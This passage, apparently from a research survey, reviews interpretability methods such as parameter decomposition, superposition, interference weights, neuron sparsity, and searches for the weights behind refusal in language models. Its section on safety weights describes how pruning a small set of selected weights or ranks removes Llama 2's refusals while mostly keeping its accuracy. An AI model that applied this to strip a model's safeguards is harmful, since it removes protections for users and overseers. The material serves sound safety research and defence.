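Adapters trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both measures. Adapters trained on only 10 examples beat it on nearby text, which they had trained on, but did worse on text in general. The manual edit therefore has an advantage only when examples are scarce.

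Even this comparison depends on the decomposition. The adapters' training examples were places where the chosen subcomponent was important, so someone without the decomposition would have had to collect them differently. The success score also covers only places where that subcomponent is active, so an emoticon where it is inactive doesn't count against the edit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example "cherry picked", since they chose a task that seemed to have a few parts dedicated to it. They also say that this was the first editing technique they tried and that better ones probably exist.

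### Which steps needed a person

VPD finds the parts without anyone specifying what to look for, but people have to tune it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to adjust at least the penalty on importance and two learning rates for each new model. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled the 10,000 most active subcomponents using examples of text. The searches for the bracket and pronoun circuits were also automatic once someone had chosen the prompt and the answer. But the researchers traced the flow of information through these circuits by hand, and a person chose the emoticon part and designed the edit.

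A later experiment at Goodfire shows how much such reading can help. In *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a researcher tried to remove German from the same model without harming its English. An automatic ranking picked 16 subcomponents, and fine-tuning adjusted only the strength of each. This worked, but it often badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The researcher then read the labels and found that only one of the 16 mentioned German alone.

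Adjusting that one number reduced the model's performance on German to chance after about four tokens of German training text, whereas adapters needed 32. Its French and Spanish were almost unaffected, even though nothing in the training protected them. Its Italian did get worse, and the "German" part turned out to be active on Italian too. The researcher admits that the method is cheating in a sense, because the decomposition and its labels had already used plenty of German text.

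A person needed a rough idea of what the part was for, but didn't have to work out how it contributes to German. The automatic label was good enough to improve the choice but not to predict the damage to Italian. The ranking might have led to the same choice if its score had penalised harm to other languages, but the researcher hadn't thought to include that penalty.

### The cost, and decomposing only what matters

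VPD requires a lot of computation. The run took 400,000 steps and processed about 13 billion tokens. Going by its published dimensions, the importance function has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Based on a rough estimate from these settings, the whole decomposition took about four times as much computation as training the model.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what the model uses on chosen inputs. Their method uses two streams of text, the target inputs and ordinary text. It also gives each matrix a catch-all part of unlimited complexity. On ordinary text the catch-all is always on, so it can hold everything unrelated to the target. On target inputs the adversary can switch it off, so the small parts have to carry out the model's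 computation without it.

The training data has to include ordinary text, because training a decomposition only on the target does nothing to make the parts accurate for anything else. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained only on the target, the parts reproduced the target outputs, but removing any of them badly damaged the model's output on other text.

Their largest test used CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. On the same four-layer model, they found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition took. With only those subcomponents running, the model diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English text, this CSS-only model mostly predicted "the".

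The 1,638 parts are roughly sufficient for CSS, but many also help with other text, so removing them all would damage much more than the model's performance on CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey shortlisted parts that are often active on CSS and rarely elsewhere, then inspected them by hand. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing individual parts of this kind made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on other languages unchanged.

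The researchers had cleaner results with two short phrases in a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 Small. Programmers usually follow "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Using the decomposition, the researchers found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one phrase. Removing the subcomponents specific to one phrase erased its completion and left the model almost unchanged on other text. When the researchers swapped the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried, the model completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". The swap is more convincing than the removal because the training had not optimised for it.

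Two runs from different random starting points gave closely matching results when the target was just these two phrases. Full decompositions of the four-layer model match less well. The average similarity between the best-matching directions in two runs is only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical. Some of this variation is harmless, since the same computation can be split among a group of parts in different ways. But it is a reason not to treat any single list of 10,000 parts as definitive.

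Vigouroux and Sharkey call the two phrases a relatively easy target and expect removing knowledge about the world to take more work. The list of subcomponents found in the four-layer model also depends on the target. The targeted method found 77 for the two phrases, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same inputs. If two mechanisms always act together on the target text, the targeted method can merge them into one subcomponent, so the engineer has to choose examples varied enough to separate them.

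### Larger models

In a May 2026 post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, its authors wrote that the approach was "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Four months later, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) reported less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*, after applying VPD to a single matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For VPD's parts in Gemma-2-2B, the language model chose correctly 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

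Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% there, and they also ran it on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. The method ties each part to a feature in the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the output of that one matrix, which is a much more direct training signal than the whole model's output many layers later. But they dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and survive ablation in any combination, after finding that these had mixed or negative effects. Their method is therefore more open to something like the lookup-table cheat, although edits to individual parts are some evidence against it. VPD might also have done better with more tuning by its inventors.

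### Backups and parts that are always on

Adversarial ablation can still miss redundant parts. In the capped network, once A counts as important, the output stays at 1 whatever the adversary does to B, so the penalty on importance favours leaving B out. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed the problem in a toy network trained to copy a number in two separate layers, either of which was enough. Their method missed many of the redundant parts. They saw no sign of this with the numpy and pandas phrases, but found preliminary evidence of it in the CSS decomposition. An engineer who removed every part the method listed could leave a working backup in the catch-all.

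All these methods also rely on parts being unimportant for some inputs. A commenter on the May 2026 post objected that the circuits most worth finding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. An author replied that VPD can find such parts, such as a pair of parts that directs attention to the previous word and matters almost everywhere. But the author expected trouble if one layer had many circuits all in use at every position. An agent's goals might well be like that, since they could influence nearly everything it does.

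## How widely learned knowledge is spread across neurons and weights

Parts with backups and parts that are always on are both hard to isolate, and researchers often put such difficulties down to knowledge being "distributed". The word has at least three meanings, which cause trouble for different searches and edits:

| Meaning | Example | Searches it harms | Edits it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: many weights per behaviour | A thousand weights each supply a thousandth of the push towards refusal | Testing one component at a time, because each effect is tiny | Freezing, because it ties up many weights |
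| Sharing: many behaviours per weight | One neuron pushes towards refusal and also carries the one in additions | Any search whose score leaves out the other behaviours | Removal and freezing, because both affect the other behaviours |
| Redundancy: several routes to one behaviour | Either of two neurons can produce a refusal | Switching off one component at a time | Removal, because the remaining route takes over |

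A behaviour can have any of these properties without the others. Spread means that more weights must be frozen to preserve a behaviour, but it need not stop an edit, since ROME can override facts that many neurons help to recall. Redundancy makes a behaviour harder to remove but could help to preserve it, because one intact route is enough until later training outweighs it. Sharing is probably the most serious problem for anyone who hopes to edit or freeze weights without understanding them, because even when a search finds exactly the right weights, an engineer may be unable to change them without affecting other behaviours.

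### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the best-known explanation for sharing. Suppose two neurons have to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about chemistry and whether it is in verse. The network can give each feature its own direction, spaced evenly around a circle:

- French: (1, 0)
- Chemistry: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Verse: (−0.5, −0.87)

The two numbers are what the feature adds to the two neurons' activations. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results, and treats anything below zero as zero. Before that last step, the readings are:

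| Features present | Activations | French | Chemistry | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and chemistry | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 in the first row is interference, which does no harm there because the later layer treats it as zero. When two features are present, interference halves both readings, and when all three are present, it reduces all three to zero. The arrangement still works well if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that contain any of them contain more than one.

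Errors get worse as more features are packed into the same neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes five concepts in two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together can look like "apple". With five evenly spaced directions, if two features two steps apart are both active, each gets a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62.

An engineer looking for the chemistry neuron would find that neither neuron is specific to chemistry. Switching off the first erases the French reading and lowers the readings for chemistry and verse from 1 to 0.75. Switching off the second leaves French texts unaffected but makes chemistry and verse produce identical activations.

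Searching over weights instead of neurons doesn't help. Suppose a later neuron reads the two activations with weights u₁ and u₂. Before any cut-off at zero, its response to a feature with the direction (x, y) is

response = u₁x + u₂y

The three directions add up to (0, 0), so the three responses add up to zero for any weights. A search therefore can't find separate weights for each feature. An edit that raises the response to chemistry by 1 must lower the other two by 1 in total. Freezing the responses to French and chemistry also freezes the response to verse, so the neuron can't learn anything new about verse.

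Large models have much more room for features. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by about 0.016. One feature therefore barely disturbs another, although a hundred active at once would typically disturb it by about 0.16. Superposition on this scale would make it difficult, but not impossible, to edit one feature without affecting others.

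A neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that features can be at right angles to one another without lining up with neurons. If two features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, but reading one feature doesn't interfere with reading the other. A search over neurons would fail to separate these features, but a method that looks for directions, such as parameter decomposition, could separate them completely.

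### Interference in a tiny language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic looked for interference in a real but very small language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 numbers.

Turner and colleagues studied a language model's virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, found by multiplying together the matrices between them. For example, the model has a virtual weight from each input token to each possible next token. There are about 16.8 million of these, all computed from two matrices that contain about 2.1 million numbers in total. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, so some will have values they would not have if it could. Turner and colleagues call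 such a virtual weight an interference weight if it connects interpretable units and is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still gets the right answer because several paths contribute to the prediction. "E" scores fairly high on all three main paths, though it doesn't rank first on any of them.

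The researchers measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over the text of (variance of the weight's contributions to the logits)

The variance is over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token. If that token has a probability of 0.5, the variance is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the effectiveness on that prediction is 0.5. If the probability is 0.0001, the effectiveness is about 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it only promotes tokens that the rest of the model makes very unlikely.

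Helpfulness is whether the change is an improvement:

helpfulness = (average loss without the weight) − (average loss with it)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so measuring their helpfulness takes a lot of text. Measuring it for one sample of weights took a billion tokens.

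By these measures, the weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights from the whole model, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% were dead, and the remaining 40% or so were harmful on average, although many effects were too small for their sign to be certain.

Most of these weights have little effect. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70%, the loss, which was about 3.3 at the end of training, rose by only 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The great majority of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

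This is fairly good news for automated search, if the search ranks weights by their effects rather than their size. Size can mislead even when a weight isn't harmful. The largest weights into a feature that detects line breaks came from positions in the text, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancelled their effect. If only one path were frozen, later training could upset that balance.

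The results are less encouraging for editing. A virtual weight is a product of the model's real weights, so an engineer can't delete it directly. Changing one of the 256 numbers that represent "IN" normally changes the virtual weights from "IN" to all 4,096 next tokens. There are also many virtual weights to keep. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the 331 million virtual weights carry 90% of the total helpfulness. That is about eight million, nearly three times the number of real weights in the model.

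They suspect that better units would give a sparser description, because the tool they used to divide the MLP into features is imperfect. The tool's flaws can't explain the case of "IN" and "utions", because both are ordinary tokens. The measurements take too much compute to repeat across a frontier model, so nobody knows how common harmful weights are in such a model. Anthropic had earlier found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens, which fits the same pattern.

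### The case for single-purpose neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues that neural networks are much less tangled than most of the field believes. Cammarata returns to InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that supplied some of the original evidence for superposition. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense.

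Cammarata blames hard-to-interpret neurons on ordinary faults in the model's design, made worse by weak tools. After changes to the architecture that kept model size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. They did not become less coherent, as would be expected if small networks had to pack unrelated things together.

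The essay also reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately because the two can have different meanings. About 90% of these had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to neurons' jobs growing during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

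That explanation makes neurons easier to understand but not always safer to edit. Switching off the "iy" neuron would still affect "do it yourself", even if the history behind the connection makes sense. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the tester includes.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, although it looks polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that a neuron's meaning is fairly stable across layers.

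The words "at once" matter for editing because a neuron that contributes to chemistry in one text and poetry in another passes this test, but removing it damages both. The John neuron would pass too, and switching it off to make a model worse at hacking might also make it worse at naming the Gospels.

Older evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that explanations of AlexNet, an early image model, are less complete and harder to understand when they use individual neurons than when they use directions that combine many neurons. AlexNet may have design faults like those Cammarata blames in InceptionV1, but some later models may have them too.

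Weights could interfere with each other even if every neuron had a single purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B, all the MLP neurons write to the same residual stream, which has only one dimension for every 112 neurons, so their output directions can't all be at right angles. Later layers that read from this stream will therefore pick up some of what they don't need, as in the example with French, chemistry and verse. Cammarata could be largely right about what neurons do, and Turner about the connections between them.

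### How many neurons a task uses

Even a neuron with only one function may share it with thousands of others. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a simple grammatical skill is spread across the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. For example, the correct verb after "The athlete that the managers" is "like", not "likes".

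The experiment used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons and 40 more to test them. A sufficiency test replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages, and a necessity test did the same to the chosen ones. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests. That is roughly 0.04% of the model's neurons, though some may be counted more than once because a neuron counts separately at each position in the sentence.

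The necessity test checks for redundancy as well as spread, because the network would have kept the skill if another group of neurons could have performed it. But the tests left the attention heads running, and choosing between two forms of a verb is much simpler than refusing harmful requests.

Earlier studies had found neurons much less efficient than the features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with two changes. They measured neurons before the MLP's second matrix mixes their activations, whereas many earlier studies had measured the mixture. This change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which, for a given input, treats each curved function in the network as multiplication by a fixed number. In the earlier network whose output is a + b, capped at 1, RelP would multiply the sum, 2, by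 a fixed 0.5. It would give a and b a score of 0.5 each, the same as integrated gradients, but with one backward pass instead of several.

The researchers also found small groups of neurons for separate steps of a reasoning task, such as identifying the state a city is in before naming that state's capital. Changing these groups' activations changed the model's answer.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) asked how many neurons a model needs for text in general. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. For each token, they kept the most strongly active 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

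The 7.8% figure is for one token at a time, and the next token may depend on a different 7.8% of the neurons. If each token used a random 7.8%, 50 tokens would together use 98% of the neurons. Real selections overlap more than random ones, but an engineer who wants to freeze an ability still has to protect every neuron that any relevant token depends on.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so larger models may be harder to inspect despite using a smaller share.

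A model can also lose a rare ability while its average loss rises only slightly. If refusals involve one token in 10,000 and removing some neurons doubles the loss on those tokens, the average rises by only about 0.01%. testingthewaters (2026) makes a related objection to both Goodfire pieces in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Tests on familiar text may make interpretability look easier than it is, because one purpose of studying a model's internals is to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A search for the weights behind a safety behaviour should measure that behaviour directly, including on unusual prompts.

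### Can people now understand whole models?

Cammarata's essay got a great deal of attention and some sharp criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises responses from an October report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models, and that the essay misleads the public about this. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

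Potts's criticism came before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which give some evidence for the claims about neurons. Hilton's criticism is harder to answer. Researchers could succeed 90% of the time at naming what neurons do and still understand very little about how they work together, since there are billions of pairs of neurons alone. Cammarata concedes that the good news has limits and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

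Major laboratories have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by splitting them into interpretable parts, but now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

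The reasons are partly about urgency. Lindsey points to recent cases of unwanted behaviour that needed investigation, and to models that increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. The team has also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. This is a judgement about priorities and doesn't show that neurons are tangled. An engineer who only wants to freeze or edit a behaviour needs much less than a complete account, but still enough to predict the side effects.

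### Agents that write and test descriptions

Automated descriptions of neurons could help predict those side effects. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its strong activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One exception responds mainly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes.

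AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. To test a description, the researchers gave it to another model, the judge, which had three tasks:

1. Say whether the neuron will activate in a passage. The judge was 95% accurate at telling such passages from random text.
2. Predict the neuron's activation on each token. The researchers switched the neuron off and put the predicted values in its place, in the range where it is strongly active. This recovered 73% of the damage that they judged recoverable.
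3. Write a passage that activates the neuron. The judge's passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy. A judge given only the description "places in America" could probably distinguish passages about Colorado from random ones, but that description would be a poor guide to what an edit might damage. The second test is stricter, because a vague description leads to wrong activations and a higher loss. It still provides little information about weak activations, where Tigges and colleagues find that neurons matter less and are harder to describe.

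Descriptions of neurons also need to be compared with a case where there is nothing to find. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a study in which brain scans, analysed with the standard methods of the time, showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They warn that several popular interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An agent will nearly always produce a description when asked for one, so a good check is to have it describe random directions too and see whether its descriptions of real neurons do much better. Tigges and colleagues included random directions in their analysis of what neurons do.

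A description can also be accurate and still leave out what an editor needs. An older automated description of the John neuron covers when it activates but doesn't mention "John", so a search of such descriptions for that name would miss the neuron. The selection method that Shone and Dunlap used to audit fine-tuned models can avoid this problem because it also considers the words each neuron promotes. Neurons selected this way generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

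Agents can do this for hundreds of thousands of neurons, far more than people could examine by hand. People still have to set the threshold for a weak activation, check the descriptions of neurons they plan to change, and judge the side effects. For example, Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An agent can report these responses, but an engineer who wants to remove the model's knowledge of the *Titanic* has to decide how much loss of its knowledge of steam engines is acceptable.

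## Safety weights: do different searches find the same ones?

Even an accurate description of a neuron is little help if the next search selects a different one. Similarly, a list of weights that changes with the test questions is a poor target for freezing or editing. For example, a search that uses questions about drugs might return one list of weights behind refusal, and a search that uses questions about fraud might return another. Freezing the first list may then leave refusals about fraud unprotected, and editing it may change only how the model answers questions about drugs.

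### Scoring weights for safety and for usefulness

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, developed a search that later studies often reuse. They applied it to two chat models from the Llama 2 family, with 7 and 13 billion weights. The search needs two sets of examples, one of harmful requests with refusals and one of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Every weight gets a score on each set. One of the scores, called SNIP, is

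score = average over the examples of |weight × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)|

The score estimates how much the loss on the example answers would change if the weight became zero. A second score, Wanda, needs no gradients. It multiplies the size of the weight by the typical size of its input activation.

The weights with the highest scores on refusals turned out to be a bad choice. Removing them destroyed the smaller model's refusals, but it also cut its average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would score. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so many weights matter for both. Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted one list from the other:

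safety-critical weights = (top q% on refusals) − (top p% on ordinary instructions)

Removing under 3% of the weights, chosen in this way, made the smaller model comply with nearly all the harmful test requests, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks (the rank-one pieces of a weight matrix), chosen the same way, had a similar effect. In one setting, accuracy stayed at 0.58 while compliance rose to 71% on plain requests and above 90% under two kinds of attack.

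The result for ranks is the more convincing of the two. Guessing would score about 0.38 on the six tests, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance, which would include garbled answers.

Li and Kim sorted larger units, such as whole neurons, into four groups instead of two. Safety-critical units matter mainly for refusing, utility-critical units mainly for being useful, mixed units for both, and redundant units for neither. In the ten-neuron network from the first section, neurons 1 to 3 are safety-critical, and neuron 4 is mixed because it also carries the one in additions. Neurons 5 to 8 are utility-critical, and neurons 9 and 10 are redundant, meaning unused rather than kept as backups.

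Subtraction discards the mixed group. This is fine for removing refusals, since switching off neurons 1 to 3 ends them all and leaves addition intact. But an engineer who froze only those three would leave neuron 4, half of the second refusal pair, free to change. Backups can also cause a search to sort neurons wrongly. Switching off any one of neurons 1 to 3 changes nothing, so a search that tested neurons one at a time would label all three redundant and neuron 4 utility-critical.

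### Ten datasets, ten lists

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (February 2026), Li, Su and colleagues tested whether four published searches return the same result when the harmful questions change. They ran each of three searches on its original dataset and on nine new samples of the same size from a public collection of harmful questions. All ten datasets mixed several kinds of harm. These tests used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 13 billion weights. The fourth search, SafeLayer, looks for a block of neighbouring layers, and they tried it on Llama, Gemma and Phi models.

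They measured overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the number of components on all ten lists divided by the number on at least one. A value of 1 means the lists are identical.

| Search | What it selects | Overlap of the ten lists | Overlap without components also used on harmless queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
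| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a weight matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a trained adapter | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | A block of layers | No consistent block | No consistent block |

The figure of 0.01 comes from NLSR on a Mistral model. An adapter stores a change to the model as the product of two small matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12. Two training runs could therefore make the same change to the model and still produce different lists, which may explain part of the disagreement.

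SafeLayer's first step gave consistent results. On all ten datasets, the models began to treat harmful and harmless questions differently in about the same middle layers. The second step looks for the exact edges of this block of layers by scaling layers up or down and counting how often the model rejects harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for judging rejections was unavailable, so Li and colleagues wrote their own, and they could not reproduce the published counts. On Llama 2, rejections peaked at several different upper edges (layers 16, 20, 24 and 29), although the method assumes a single block. The method may therefore find roughly the same region each time but not the same boundaries.

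### How much overlap would chance produce?

An overlap of 0.3 sounds low, but random lists would overlap far less. Take two random lists that each contain 3% of a million weights, or 30,000. On average, 3% of the first list, or 900 weights, will also be on the second. The union is 30,000 + 30,000 − 900 = 59,100, so the expected overlap is 900 / 59,100, or about 1.5%. For any share q, the formula is

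expected overlap of two random lists ≈ q / (2 − q)

Li and colleagues compared ten lists at once, which makes the chance level even lower. If each list held a random 3% of the weights, a given weight would have a probability of 0.03¹⁰ of being on all ten, so even a model with 7 billion weights would almost certainly have no such weight. With lists of that size, SNIP scored 0.33 on the smaller Llama 2 model and Wanda scored 0.62.

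Requiring a weight to be on all ten lists also makes the agreement look weaker than it is. Suppose each search selects 100 weights, of which 83 are on every list and 17 are on no other list. The intersection is 83 and the union is 83 + 170 = 253, so the overlap is 0.33, the same as SNIP's. The real lists may differ from this example, but ten lists of equal size can reach 0.33 only if pairs of them share, on average, at least about 70% of their weights. Li and colleagues' description of their results as "low to moderate overlap" therefore understates the agreement for SNIP and Wanda.

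The drop after excluding weights used on harmless queries is more worrying. With SNIP's 3% lists, removing the top 3% of weights for harmless queries lowered the overlap from 0.33 to 0.22, and removing the top 7% lowered it to 0.19. In the example, removing 41 of the 83 shared weights and none of the others would have a similar effect, lowering the overlap to 42 / 212, or 0.20. This suggests that many of the weights the searches agree on are ones the model uses for nearly everything. The searches agree less on the weights specific to safety, which an engineer would most want to find.

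### Why the lists differ

Low overlap has at least three possible explanations. The model may use different weights to refuse different kinds of request, so that there is no single safety region. Several sets of weights may do the same job, with each search finding only one of them. Or the scores may be noisy, and the weights that appear on only one list may have little to do with refusal.

Some results favour the first explanation. For SafeNeuron, nine of the ten datasets were samples from one collection and had nearly identical content, while the tenth, the original dataset, came from elsewhere. On a Llama 3 model, after excluding neurons used on harmless queries, adding the last of the nine samples reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Sampling noise alone would not produce such a difference.

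Li and colleagues also ran searches on one kind of harm at a time, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, lists from more similar topics overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. But these correlations rest on only five topics, and some of SNIP's could easily be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

Switching the input from text to images can affect which safety neurons a search finds much more than changing the topic does. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models that handle both images and text. Searches with harmful text found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, mostly in the middle layers, while searches with harmful images found zero to nine, in no consistent place. Freezing the neurons found with text might therefore do little to preserve refusals of harmful images.

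The scores can't be pure noise, because removing the selected weights breaks refusal. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) repeated Wei and colleagues' procedure on four other models. In three of them, removing the selected components let at least 85% of attacks succeed and lowered accuracy by less than 8%. But a list can contain enough of the right weights to break refusal and still include many that don't matter.

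Comparing lists can't settle the question, and Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and actual refusals to future work. A better experiment would remove only the weights on which two lists disagree, then count refusals. In their simplest forms, the three explanations predict different results:

| Weights removed | Different weights for different harms | Redundant weights | Noisy scores |
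|---|---|---|---|
| Those only on the drugs list | Fewer refusals about drugs | Little change | Little change |
| Those only on the cybercrime list | Fewer refusals about cybercrime | Little change | Little change |
| Both groups | Fewer refusals about both | Fewer refusals about both | Little change |

The tester should also remove equally large weights at random, since removing enough of any weights will damage a model. Repeating each search with many more questions would be a further check, because a larger sample should reduce noise but preserve real differences between topics.

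A search can return the same neurons every time and still pick ones that don't produce refusals. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selected neurons whose activations help a simple classifier tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but a neuron can respond differently to harmful prompts without helping the model refuse them. Wei and colleagues tried a similar classifier on attention heads, and more than half of the heads could distinguish the two kinds of prompt with over 95% accuracy. Removing the best of these heads broke refusal less effectively than removing the weights left after subtraction.

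Behrouzi and colleagues then trained models to refuse by updating only the neurons they had selected, which cut the average success rate of jailbreaks on text-only models from 44.5% to 1.1%. Editing these neurons evidently works well, but, as with editing facts, that doesn't show that the model's existing refusals depend on them.

### Directions instead of individual weights

Searches might agree on directions even when they disagree on individual weights. Suppose one search describes a safety-related change to two weights as (0.71, 0.70) and another as (0.70, 0.71). The directions are almost identical, but if each search lists only the weight with the largest change, the lists don't overlap. Searches can also agree on the weights but disagree on the direction. The changes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but a search that ignores signs would rank their weights identically.

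Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, a method first published in July 2025, claim that safety depends on a small set of directions, a low-rank subspace, that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from the model's general abilities. Their method uses these directions to repair a model that has lost its refusals:

1. Train a copy of the original, safe model on 500 harmful answers, and subtract the copy's weights from the safe model's. The difference includes what the model needs to refuse, along with unrelated changes.
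2. Run the safe model on 128 harmful requests with refusals, and find the main directions in each layer's outputs.
3. Keep only the part of the weight difference that lies along those directions, and add it to the model that needs repair.

The repair is

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × P × (safe weights − unsafe weights)

where P is the matrix that keeps the chosen directions and α sets the strength. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B learned to sort questions by topic from training data that also contained harmful examples. Afterwards it refused only 4% of the requests in a standard harmful set. The repair raised this to 100% and left its accuracy at sorting questions at 64%, compared with 63% before. An older method that adds back the difference without restricting it to these directions reduced accuracy to 25%. The repair also worked about equally well with anywhere from 64 to 512 harmful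 requests in the second step.

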